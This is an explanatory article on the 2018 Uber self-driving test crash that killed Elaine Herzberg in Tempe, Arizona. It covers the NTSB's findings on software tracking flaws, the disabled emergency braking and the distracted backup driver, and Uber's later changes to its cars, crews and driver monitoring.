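# How Uber, regulators and the courts responded to the 2018 self-driving test death in Tempe

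## The crash and the safeguards that were missing

On the night of Sunday 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. A computer was driving, and the Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if it made a mistake. For most of the last six seconds before the crash, she was looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. Uber halted its road tests and resumed them nine months later under different rules. Federal investigators asked regulators to supervise such testing, and Arizona prosecutors charged the driver. A central question is whether the remedy strengthened human oversight of the computer or used machines to monitor the person in the driver's seat.

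Most of the evidence comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport crashes. It makes recommendations but cannot regulate, and it does not assign legal blame. Its findings are in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and its staff wrote separate factual reports on the car's software and on how Uber ran its tests.

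### The test programme

Uber set up its Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG) in 2015 to build a self-driving vehicle. By March 2018 the division employed more than 1,000 people. Its Tempe site had 40 modified Volvo XC90s, 254 vehicle operators and 16 supervisors.

Each car had an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that did the whole driving task, including steering, changing lanes, overtaking and stopping at lights. It worked only on routes that Uber ATG had already mapped. A lidar unit on the roof measured distances with laser light, and eight radars and a ring of cameras covered the surroundings. In Tempe, Uber ATG capped the speed at 45 mph and kept the cars off highways and out of heavy rain and snow, but allowed testing at night.

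Uber ATG expected the unfinished ADS to make mistakes, so it put a backup driver (the NTSB's term is "vehicle operator") in the driver's seat. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, a backup driver had to watch everything the car did, keep her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake, and take control if the car ran a red light, strayed from its lane or did anything else unsafe. She also had to log odd events on a tablet mounted in the centre of the dashboard.

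The backup driver on 18 March was 44 and had worked for Uber ATG since June 2017. She left the garage at 9:14 p.m. to drive an 11.2-mile loop that Uber's test cars had already covered about 50,000 times. At 9:58 she was on her second lap, and the ADS had been in control for 19 minutes.

### The last six seconds

To avoid other road users, the ADS had to predict where they were going. It first classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then used the class to assign a likely goal. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. Finally, it projected the object's path from that goal and the object's tracking history, which was the set of locations where the sensors had already recorded it.

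According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the flaw that mattered in Tempe was that whenever the software changed an object's class, it dropped the object's tracking history and began again as if the object had just appeared. The software also assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class, so it treated them as standing still.

The sequence below follows the NTSB's reconstruction from the car's own data.

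| Seconds before impact | Class the ADS gave Herzberg | Path the ADS predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar) | Standing still, out of the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, out of the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and along the left lane |
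| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, out of the car's way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Herzberg was walking across the road from left to right. The sensors had collected a few seconds of her positions, which would probably have been enough to show this. But the system discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, and when the classification stayed the same, it used the goal assigned to that class to predict that she would travel straight along the neighbouring lane.

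Uber ATG had also not programmed the ADS to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. This is harder to excuse than the tracking flaw, because the company trained backup drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they met them routinely. The software could in principle have projected a mid-block crossing from a person's observed speed if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, but it never classified Elaine Herzberg as one. The reason is less clear than most accounts suggest. In IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the journalist Mark Harris reported that the ADS could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB wrote something similar in one passage of its final report, but in another it wrote that the ADS could identify pedestrians and lacked only the assumption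 that they might jaywalk.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, and the ADS planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she had moved too far across for that plan to work, and the ADS detected an emergency only then.

The ADS then began what Uber ATG called action suppression, a one-second delay before it could brake hard. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and to look for another path, and it gave the backup driver time to take over. The design depended on the driver acting within that second, but no alarm sounded when it began. According to Harris, the car alerted her at the start of the delay, but the NTSB's timeline places the alarm at the end, 0.2 seconds before impact, as the ADS began to plan a gradual slowdown.

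The operator looked up about a second before impact. She took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. The car had slowed from nearly 45 mph a few seconds earlier because the automated driving system was preparing for a right turn at the next junction, not because it was responding to Herzberg.

### Two braking systems, two different gaps

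The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018 described two separate braking arrangements, one involving equipment that Volvo had built into the car and the other involving Uber's own software. They had different causes, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. News coverage in 2018 tended to merge the two. Relying on the NTSB report, Fortune (2018) reported that the car's automatic braking system "was disabled", and KQED reported that the car did not slow down because its built-in emergency braking was disabled.

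Volvo sold the XC90 with forward collision warning, which alerts a driver to an imminent collision, and automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes if the driver does nothing. Both could detect pedestrians and cyclists. They worked whenever a person was driving but switched off automatically whenever Uber's automated driving system (ADS) took over. Volvo had made it possible to disable them this way. Both companies gave investigators the same two reasons for doing so. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if Volvo's AEB and Uber's ADS sent braking commands at the same time.

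Both problems were real, but Uber ATG and Volvo solved them before testing resumed. In the meantime, the car had lost a safety layer, a safeguard that can prevent or soften a crash when another safeguard fails.

Volvo simulated the crash with its forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In the simulations, the warning alerted the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking began at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of the 20 cases, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

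Volvo had an interest in that result, and its model assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant pace. The pedestrian function's stated range also ended at 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed as it approached. But tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, give the result some outside support. Thatcham sent a standard 2017 XC90 at the crash speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it. The NTSB said only that Volvo's systems might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe, which seems about right.

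Uber ATG deliberately restricted how the ADS could brake. It limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 g, although Tempe police calculated that the car could have averaged 0.92 g on that stretch of road. It also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed. A situation that needed more than either limit counted as an emergency and triggered the one-second delay. If the danger was still there after the delay, the software checked whether braking within the limits would avoid the collision. If so, the ADS braked up to the limits; otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently.

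The ADS would brake hard to prevent a likely crash, but would barely brake to soften one that was certain. The NTSB's early statement that emergency manoeuvres were "not enabled" under computer control simplified this.

Uber ATG built in the delay because it was worried about false alarms. An immature system detects hazards that are not there, and a car that brakes hard for no reason endangers whoever is behind it. The worry had some basis. Between September 2016 and March 2018, other drivers ran into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times, although the NTSB did not report how many of those collisions followed needless braking. The NTSB accepted that pausing before a drastic manoeuvre could be reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining the delay with a system that then did not brake to mitigate a crash, while Volvo's AEB was also switched off. It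 found that the ADS was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions than the equipment it had replaced.

Judging by the published figures, the delay did less harm than the braking limits or the four seconds in which the software kept losing track of where Herzberg was heading. At a jerk of 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 metres per second squared, and the ADS had only 1.2 seconds. If Uber ATG had left out the delay but kept the limits, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, by a rough calculation. In the simulation, Volvo's AEB began braking only 0.2 seconds before the ADS registered the emergency, but it usually avoided her altogether, presumably because its brakes came on harder and faster.

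### One driver instead of two

With Volvo's systems off and Uber's braking limited, the backup driver was the only safeguard left for an emergency of this kind. Until the autumn of 2017, each car had carried two operators. The one in the driver's seat watched the road, while the one in the front passenger seat logged events on a laptop, called out road signs, helped navigate and talked to the base.

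In September and October 2017 Uber ATG merged the two jobs. The cars' new tablet had reduced logging an event to one or two taps, and Uber told investigators that one person could now manage both tasks and that the change allowed it to put more test cars on the road. The driver in the Tempe crash had begun her training as a second operator and switched to working alone on 25 October 2017, just under five months before the crash.

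The NTSB thought that the tablet had made logging simpler but the driver's job harder overall, because the driver now had to look away from the road to use it. That extra work was not the problem in this crash. The driver first told investigators that she had been monitoring the interface and that neither of her phones was in use, but according to the tablet's log, she did not touch it in the last 19 minutes and it displayed nothing that required her attention. The absence of a second person mattered more, because a passenger could have helped watch the road and could have seen that the driver was watching television.

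The driver was watching, or at least looking towards, her phone for much of the trip. Records from the streaming service show a programme playing continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. Investigators timed her glances using footage from a camera that faced her. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash, and for 34 percent of that time she was looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, enough time for a car to travel a third of a mile at 45 mph. It happened on the same section of Mill Avenue, on the first lap, about 23 minutes before the crash. In the final three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted three seconds or more.

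Uber ATG had the means to notice this kind of behavior. The footage came from a camera in its own monitoring equipment, and managers said they checked recordings at random, though they could not document how often. They told investigators that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a rule violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's footage before the crash.

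Uber ATG must have known that some backup drivers were breaking its phone rule, because reviews of the recordings caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018. Its disciplinary policy classed using a phone while operating a test vehicle among the most serious infractions, for which the penalty was dismissal. The company dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the other nine. The reviews were occasional and prompted by complaints, so regular checks would very likely have caught more drivers. Uber ATG also relied on drivers to report one another, which must have become less effective once they worked alone.

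Uber ATG had never disciplined the driver, and it gave her a bonus for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017. She had spent 152 hours in cars under computer control and had completed this loop in that mode 73 times.

### Automation complacency

Those 73 runs are central to the NTSB's explanation of her behaviour, which was automation complacency. This is the decline in a person's monitoring of an automated system that seldom fails. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aircraft cockpits and simulated industrial plants. The NTSB had also found it in earlier investigations, including those of crashes in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018, in which drivers relied too heavily on cars that could steer and keep their distance but still needed constant supervision.

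People are worse at catching failures in a system that rarely fails, so each improvement in the machine makes its human monitor less dependable. A backup driver who had to keep grabbing the wheel would stay alert, but after dozens of trips around the same loop without trouble, she reasonably learns that nothing happens when she looks away. Drivers would have drawn the same lesson from Uber's fleet record. In 37 crashes and incidents under computer control before March 2018, the test car was the striking vehicle only twice, once when it hit a bent post and once when it hit a parked car after the backup driver had swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

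Complacency only partly describes what the driver did. It usually means that attention drifts, but she put the phone in the console about 15 minutes before she set off, and the programme was already playing when the car reached a public road. The NTSB called the 26.5-second glance a clear case of deliberate distraction, and it also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. Both can be true, since months of uneventful laps may explain why watching television in a moving car had come to feel safe to her. That doesn't make her watching accidental, and how much of the responsibility was hers became a matter for the criminal case.

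Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, attributed complacency to both the driver and her employer in a statement attached to the final report. He thought the driver's 73 successful trips explained her conduct, and that Uber ATG had removed the second operator from the car partly because the tests were going so well. This is an interpretation, since the company itself gave the tablet and the size of its fleet as its reasons. But it fits the sequence of events, and it would mean that the people who were supposed to guard against complacency had become complacent themselves.

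### What an attentive driver could have done

Footage from the car's forward-facing camera gives the misleading impression that nobody could have stopped in time, because Herzberg appears out of the dark only about two seconds before impact. If that impression were correct, the case against relying on one distracted person would be weaker. In its *Preliminary Report*, the NTSB noted that she had crossed where the street lighting did not fall directly on the road.

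Investigators who visited the site at the same hour a few days later could see much further than the camera footage showed. Police placed an officer of similar height, in dark clothes and holding a bicycle, on Herzberg's likely path while a colleague drove the crash car towards the spot at 5 mph. The driver reported seeing the figure when the car was 637 feet from the point of impact. The test overstates how far away a driver would normally have noticed her, because the car was moving slowly and the officer driving knew what to look for, but it shows that Herzberg was not invisible.

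The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but in its own estimate the NTSB did not assume that a good driver would have seen her that early. The car was then finishing a bend and coming out from under an overpass, and drivers in a bend tend to keep their eyes on their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact. Herzberg was then 243 feet ahead and stepping into the lane to the car's left, where anyone scanning the road normally should have seen her. Using the police braking figures, the NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the radar's first detection, would have stopped short of her.

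An attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The driver in the car looked up so late that only about one second remained. Two seconds is little time, and that figure assumes that full braking follows at once. The NTSB therefore concluded that an attentive driver would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### The NTSB's findings on cause

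In November 2019 the NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the backup driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Three of the contributing factors it listed concerned Uber ATG: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of backup drivers and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. The NTSB traced all three to an inadequate safety culture in the division, which had no operational safety department.

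The order of that list is weak evidence that the driver was more to blame than the company. The NTSB determines causes in order to prevent future crashes, and its regulations rule out using an investigation to settle anyone's liability. The body of the report also discusses Uber ATG far more than the driver, and the NTSB addressed none of its recommendations to individual drivers.

One of the two further contributing factors outside the company was Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Signs on the median told pedestrians to use the crosswalk 380 feet to the north, and Arizona law required her to give way to traffic. Tests found methamphetamine in her blood at a level that the NTSB took as a strong sign of impairment, and it judged that the drug had possibly affected her perception and judgement. Landsberg acknowledged that some people would see this as blaming the victim. But the median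 beside the crash site had a decorative X-shaped brick pattern that looked like a footpath, which the city later replaced with rocks. People cross roads between junctions every day, some of them impaired, and the NTSB held that Uber ATG should have planned for it.

The other was the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing. Under an executive order that Governor Doug Ducey signed in 2015, a company could test self-driving cars on Arizona's public roads as long as a licensed person could direct the vehicle if necessary and the owner could show proof of insurance or other financial cover. The company did not have to apply for permission, and Uber ATG, which always had someone in the car, never submitted an application or safety statement to the department. The order also created an oversight committee, which met twice, according to IEEE Spectrum. One member told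 investigators that the group had thought many other states' laws stifled innovation without adding much safety. The investigators also asked whether the committee or the state's transport and public safety departments had sought information from developers about the safety of their tests, and were told that they had collected none.

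## What Uber changed before it tested on public roads again

Uber ATG stopped testing its automated driving system on public roads on 19 March 2018, the day after the crash, and did not resume until 20 December. In those nine months it closed its Tempe site, laid off most of its backup drivers, changed the software that had lost track of Herzberg and installed cameras that reacted when a driver looked away. It then restarted testing on a much easier route than the one where she died.

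### From the halt to a one-mile loop

Uber halted testing at all its sites, which WESA, a Pittsburgh public radio station, listed as Pittsburgh, San Francisco, Toronto and Tempe. On 26 March Governor Ducey suspended Uber's permission to test self-driving cars in Arizona. The company's California permit expired at the end of that month, and by July it had not applied to renew it. On 23 May Uber permanently closed its Tempe operation. Almost 300 people in Arizona lost their jobs, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*. They included the driver in the crash, whose employment ended on 1 June. On 24 May Bloomberg reported that Uber planned to resume testing in Pittsburgh (*Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash*, 2018).

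Route Fifty (2018) reported that in July Uber ATG also laid off about 100 backup drivers in Pittsburgh and San Francisco and replaced them with about 55 "mission specialists". The company used this new title for both the backup driver and the second operator.

Uber's cars returned to Pittsburgh's streets on 24 July, but only with people driving them. Engadget's *Uber resumes self-driving car tests, but only in manual mode* (2018) and Claims Journal's *Uber Restarts Self-Driving Car Program in Pittsburgh* (2018) both report that one specialist drove throughout while the other recorded anything notable. Later accounts are sometimes less precise. Transport Topics, for example, wrote that Uber suspended all testing of self-driving cars for four months, which is true only if manual driving counts as testing.

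Uber planned to spend a few months practising real-life scenarios with people driving the cars, according to CBS News' *New Rules In Place As Uber's Self-Driving Vehicles Return To Pittsburgh's Streets*. This manual phase tested less than the announcements implied. CBS News listed Volvo's collision avoidance among the heightened safety features, but that equipment had always worked when a person was driving. Keeping it on while the computer drove was harder, and Uber was still finishing that work in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian*. The July announcement also included attention monitoring, PhillyVoice reported. But a person who is steering has to look at the road anyway, so the manual phase can have given Uber little evidence of whether a camera would keep someone watching while a computer steered.

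On 2 November Uber ATG submitted a safety report, *A Principled Approach to Safety*, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety. NHTSA invited developers to write such self-assessments but neither required nor approved them. Pennsylvania's transport department accepted them in place of a separate safety plan. Uber released the report with the results of two reviews, one by its own staff and one of safety culture, led by the law firm LeClairRyan and Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB.

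Two outside specialists reviewed these documents. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thought they were perhaps the most thorough that any developer had published. In Safe Autonomy's *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018), he judged that they put Uber roughly level with other companies in road-testing safety, but he found the section on the safety of the self-driving system itself mostly aspirational. He noted that Uber still relied mainly on the mission specialist for safety during tests. Brad Templeton, who had once advised Uber ATG, was less impressed. In Brad Ideas' *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan*, he called most of the report an introduction to building a self-driving car, but noted that Uber admitted it had been wrong to go down to one driver.

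Pennsylvania's approval took effect on 17 December. The Associated Press (2018) reported that it lasted a year, covered all of Allegheny County and required a second person in the car only above 25 mph. Uber put two people in every car, although it planned not to exceed that speed.

The computer-controlled tests began three days later with just two cars on a one-mile loop near Uber ATG's headquarters, according to The Drive's *Uber Self-Driving Cars Are Back on Public Roads Since Fatal Crash*. The cars ran only on weekdays, in daylight and in good weather, as Associated Press' *Uber resumes autonomous vehicle tests in Pittsburgh* (2018) reported, and they carried no passengers. In Tempe, Uber had tested at up to 45 mph, day and night, on a loop 11 times as long. A car at 25 mph has less than a third of its energy at 45 mph. The slower, shorter route probably protected the public as much as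 any single change to the car, but it also meant that Uber was not testing those changes in conditions like those of the crash. When the NTSB adopted its final report in November 2019, the cars were still on the one-mile loop.

### Changes to the car

The table sets out the main changes to the car and the crew, with the failure that each one addressed.

| Change | What it detects | Who or what responds | Failure it addresses |
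|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping Volvo's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on | An imminent collision, using Volvo's own sensors | The driver, on hearing the warning; otherwise Volvo's system brakes | Volvo's systems switched off whenever the computer drove |
| Removing action suppression | An emergency identified by the ADS | The ADS brakes without the one-second delay | The car lost a second in which it could have braked |
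| Allowing braking that only softens a crash | A collision that the ADS can no longer avoid | The ADS brakes hard anyway | The ADS slowed only gently once a crash was certain |
| Raising the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³ | Nothing; it changes how the car brakes | The brakes reach full force sooner | Braking built up too slowly |
| Keeping an object's tracking history | Movement, even if the object's class changes | The ADS predicts a path from all earlier positions | The ADS discarded Herzberg's positions |
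| Treating midblock crossing as a possible goal | A pedestrian away from a crosswalk | The ADS allows for the person crossing | The ADS did not expect jaywalkers |
| Adding a second mission specialist | Road hazards and mistakes by the ADS | The passenger alerts the driver, who takes over | One person had to watch the road and log events |
| Installing an attention camera | A driver who looks away for several seconds | A chime alerts the driver, and a supervisor reviews the video | Uber rarely checked whether drivers were watching |
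| Limiting time in the driver's seat | Nothing; it is a schedule | The driver takes a break or leaves the seat | Drivers had to stay vigilant for long periods |

Uber ATG and Volvo had to resolve two conflicts before Volvo's systems could stay on. Uber ATG moved its own radars to a different frequency to stop them interfering with Volvo's. The companies also agreed on a rule for which system takes priority when both command emergency braking. The priority depends on the circumstances, and the NTSB did not publish the rule.

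Uber's internal review had recommended an independent system that would brake in common kinds of imminent collision. Volvo's equipment uses its own radar and camera, so it can respond even when Uber's software has misinterpreted the scene. It can take up to 28 mph off the car's speed to avoid a pedestrian, which is enough, in principle, to stop the car completely from Uber's test speed of 25 mph. In tests by the European New Car Assessment Programme, a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment, travelling at up to 37 mph, avoided an adult crossing its path.

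Keeping Volvo's systems on also gave the driver a collision warning, which the Tempe car had lacked. Templeton complained that Uber's plan did not explain how the car would alert the driver to a danger while the computer was still in control. Volvo's warning partly addresses this, but it alerts the driver only to an imminent collision, not to the computer's earlier trouble identifying an object or predicting its path.

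Uber ATG phased out action suppression. It first shortened the delay to less than a second, tested the effect, and then removed it. At 25 mph a car covers about 11 metres in a second, so without the one-second delay it starts braking about 11 metres earlier. The higher jerk limit shortens the distance further. The NTSB recorded no change in the maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. If that stayed the same, the brakes now reach it in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. By a rough calculation, this cuts the stopping distance from 25 mph, measured from when the brakes begin to work, from about 16 metres to 11.

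Uber told the NTSB that removing the delay, which was meant to prevent hard braking for false emergencies, had not made such braking more common. That is mildly reassuring, but the claim covers only speeds up to 25 mph. Uber had also made many other changes at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the delay had always been unnecessary or better detection had made it so. The NTSB's reports give neither the number of false alarms nor the number of miles driven.

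Uber changed path prediction in two ways. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when it changes the object's class, and it predicts a path from all those positions and the object's likely goals. A wrong label therefore affects the prediction less, because an object whose label keeps switching between "vehicle" and "other" still has a speed and a direction. The software can also now consider that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk may be about to cross. This second change helps only if the software recognises the pedestrian, which it never did in Tempe, so the first change addresses that failure more directly.

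Uber also said that it had reduced latency, the delay between sensing something and acting on it. It said the software now measured the speed of erratically moving objects sooner and accounted for several possible outcomes when another road user's next move was uncertain. Templeton guessed that the latency might once have been very poor.

The internal review recommended that software pass simulated tests and then track tests before going on the road. Noah Zych, Uber ATG's head of system safety, told the Los Angeles Times that the track tests included a bicycle running a stop sign and a person stepping out from behind a parked car. He thought many human drivers would struggle to pass them consistently.

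According to the NTSB, Uber ATG had planned some of the technical and operational changes before the crash that killed Herzberg. The investigators did not identify which ones, so it is unclear which changes were a response to her death.

### Changes to the crew

Uber ATG went back to having two specialists in every car whenever the automated driving system (ADS) was driving. The one in the driver's seat watched the road and took over in an emergency. The one in the passenger seat logged events on the tablet and also watched the road and the behaviour of the ADS. Uber had merged the two jobs in 2017, and separating them again removed the driver's main work-related reason to look down at a screen.

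The arrangement was also stricter than the one Uber had abandoned in 2017, because the person in the passenger seat was now explicitly required to act as a second monitor. Both specialists were trained to communicate with each other while the computer was driving. If the driver misses someone stepping into the road, the passenger can call out. The driver still has to hear the warning, understand it and brake, so the passenger helps most when there are a few seconds to react.

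Before operating a test car, even manually, a new specialist had to complete 30 hours of instruction and evaluation and pass written and driving tests. The specialist then needed further training before supervising the computer. Drivers who had held the old job also had to complete at least 30 extra hours. The full course lasted at least three weeks, no longer than before. The main changes were the course's content and Uber ATG's new requirement that everyone recertify each year.

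Uber's training for the specialists behind the wheel covered distraction, fatigue, emergency manoeuvres, defensive driving and the limits of both Uber's and Volvo's systems. According to Uber's safety report, quoted in AASHTO Journal's *Uber Issues Safety Report in Hopes of Restarting Driverless Vehicle Testing*, specialists were ready to take manual control in any situation outside the conditions the company had approved for the automated driving system. They therefore had to recognise such situations early, before the car made a mistake.

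Uber ATG had previously let its drivers spend up to 10 hours at the wheel and required a break only after four and a half. The new limits were four hours in the driver's seat per shift and two hours without a break, according to the NTSB's operations report. The NTSB had found no evidence that the driver in Tempe was tired, and she had been driving for only about 45 minutes that night. The shorter limits make more sense as a guard against automation complacency, which can affect well-rested people, than as a guard against fatigue.

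Specialists also had to pass a medical examination like the one for commercial drivers, as well as drug and alcohol tests before and during employment. Uber ATG took its phone and disciplinary rules out of a general policy booklet and had each specialist sign them separately. It also set up a system for any employee to report a safety concern and ask for testing to stop. These changes were part of a wider reorganisation that included a new safety department.

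### How the attention camera works

Uber installed third-party driver monitoring in all its self-driving cars, according to ITS International's *Uber seeks to resume AV trials nearly eight months after Arizona fatality*. The equipment came from Nauto, a supplier of fleet-monitoring systems. It has one camera facing the road and another facing the driver, and it reacts while the car is moving. The old cameras had also recorded the driver, but a manager had to decide to look at the footage.

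If a driver looks down at the centre console for several seconds while the computer is driving, the Nauto system sounds a chime in the car and sends a report to the driver's supervisor, who watches the video and decides whether to act. Shorter glances don't trigger the system, because drivers have good reasons to look away from the road briefly. Uber ATG told investigators that it used the system for coaching.

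Only the chime can help at that moment. It may get the driver to look back at the road, and the passenger presumably hears it too. The NTSB described no link between the camera and the brakes, so the car would keep driving. The NTSB described a supervisor who examines the recording, although PhillyVoice reported in July that the alert would also go to a "remote monitor", which could suggest someone watching live. Reviewing the recording can correct a habit before the next shift, but it comes too late to prevent an imminent crash.

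The exact threshold matters because a car at 25 mph travels 110 feet in three seconds and more than 180 in five, but the NTSB gave it only as "several seconds". Of the driver's 23 downward glances in the last three minutes before the Tempe crash, 16 lasted less than three seconds. A camera that timed each glance separately, with a three-second threshold, would have missed those 16 but caught the long one that ended just before impact. The NTSB did not report whether the system also counted repeated short glances.

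If the threshold were so low that the chime sounded whenever a driver checked a mirror or looked down a side street, drivers would learn to ignore it, and supervisors would have to sort through many harmless clips. Neither the NTSB's account nor the coverage of Uber's 2018 report gives a false-alarm rate for the camera.

Templeton supported the monitoring but thought it could backfire. Employees under constant surveillance may become fearful and look for ways around it, and nobody can pay attention without a break. He suggested letting drivers rest their eyes briefly at safe moments, after warning the passenger to keep watch, and telling headquarters only about drivers whose overall attention fell below an expected level. Uber's two-person crew would have made such breaks possible. Using the camera for coaching may have made the surveillance less harsh, but each alert still went to a supervisor.

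Templeton also pointed out a hazard in how the driver regains control. In Uber's cars, a touch on the brake or accelerator switched off the ADS. At Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google, a backup driver had fallen asleep and brushed the pedals, which left nobody in control of the car. He proposed that the computer keep steering until it detected hands on the wheel. An attention camera or a passenger could also reduce the risk by waking the driver.

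The NTSB concluded that adding the second operator and the camera "begins to address" the oversight failures behind the crash. The caution is justified, because investigators could confirm that Uber had introduced both measures but published no results from them. The missing results include how many alerts the cameras produced, how quickly supervisors reviewed them, and how often a review led to coaching or dismissal.

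Koopman had asked for much the same information in November 2018. He wanted Uber and every other company testing on public roads to publish how often their backup drivers became distracted, so that outsiders could judge whether the breaks and the monitoring were working. Without those figures, he wrote, the public could not know whether backup drivers were an effective safeguard until a crash made the news. Koopman's request was narrower and easier to check than what Uber promised in August 2020, when it updated its safety report and said it would release more information, including a framework for arguing that its cars were safe.

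## Two readings of the remedy: stronger human oversight or machines supervising the driver

Uber ATG's changes to the car and the crew fit two explanations of what had gone wrong in Tempe. The first is that the company had asked too much of one person, which would explain why it brought back a second crew member and left the driver with only the road to watch. The second is that it had relied on people for a job they do badly, which would explain why it used software to detect the driver's lapses and let the car brake hard on its own.

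Both accounts are interpretations, since Uber and the NTSB described the changes one by one and never presented them as a choice between people and machines. But it matters which is closer to the truth, because how much a company trusts its drivers after such a crash will affect how it runs its next tests.

### The case for human oversight

After the crash, Uber ATG split the backup driver's work between two people. Its *Public Safety Officials and First Responders' Guide* (2019) calls the person behind the wheel the pilot and describes the pilot as "solely focused" on operating the vehicle safely, the job that had gone undone in Tempe. The co-pilot, in the other front seat, monitored the self-driving system and took notes on its behaviour.

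Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer, understood Uber's plans in much the same way. Writing on Safe Autonomy a month before the tests resumed, he expected safety on public roads to depend largely on the specialists' proficiency and on whether the company kept up its safety culture. He also noted that relying on specialists works only if the car always responds when the driver takes over. He could not tell from Uber's documents how far the company had applied the usual hardware safety standard to that function.

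On this reading, the new technology supports the people in the car. When Uber returned to the road with people driving, it presented the monitoring system as a way to help specialists stay focused, ITS International reported. The company's internal review also recommended finding new ways to keep drivers vigilant, and listed "technical aids" alongside training and operating procedures, according to the text reproduced by the NTSB. The chime only prompts the driver to look up. The driver then decides what to do, and a supervisor decides how to interpret the lapse. Someone watching the recording can tell whether the driver was reading a dashboard warning or watching television, but a system that measures only where the eyes point may not be able to.

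Brad Templeton, the former adviser to Uber ATG, made an argument that supports this side. He wrote in *Uber declares itself devoted to safety* that every prototype will sometimes need a person to step in, so the main question for public safety is whether the drivers and their procedures are good enough to do it. He thought Uber had failed badly at this, in part by never building a system to alert an inattentive driver. For Templeton, then, an alarm is part of a well-run human safeguard rather than a replacement for it.

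The weak point in the human-oversight reading is that Uber did not expand its crews very far. Templeton noted on Brad Ideas that almost every developer had settled on two people because a car has two front seats. He described larger options, such as putting two more observers in the back or having seven people in a chase car watch live video from the test vehicle, but thought they were overkill and expensive. Still, Uber only returned to the crew size it had used until autumn 2017 and put its new effort into equipment.

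### The case for machine supervision

The other reading focuses on whether the driver or the machine acts first in an emergency. The NTSB called the driver of the Tempe car the primary countermeasure in an emergency, and the software delayed its response for a second partly so that she could take over. In the car that Uber tested from December 2018, the ADS braked as soon as it detected the emergency, and Volvo's equipment could brake as well. Neither system waited for the driver, who could still intervene at any moment.

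The checks on the driver changed in a similar way. The outside review that Uber commissioned had recommended periodic, unannounced checks on backup drivers, according to the NTSB. A manager could have done that with the old cameras by opening a few recordings each week. Uber instead installed a system that checks drivers continuously and sends supervisors the moments it flags. Supervisors still judge each report, but the software selects what gets reported. If it misses a lapse, no person reviews that lapse unless a supervisor goes looking.

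The NTSB's final report gives this reading some support, since it says people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. After the 2016 Florida crash, the agency had already asked six makers of partly automated cars to develop better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged and to alert those who were not. If people are that bad at monitoring, a second person would also be unreliable, and it makes sense to spend the money on sensors.

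Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* (2018) reported that many companies used the same difficulty to argue that full autonomy was the safest option. They had a commercial interest in that conclusion. The argument also doesn't help much with a prototype, because a car that cannot yet recognise a woman pushing a bicycle needs someone to watch it, even if people watch badly.

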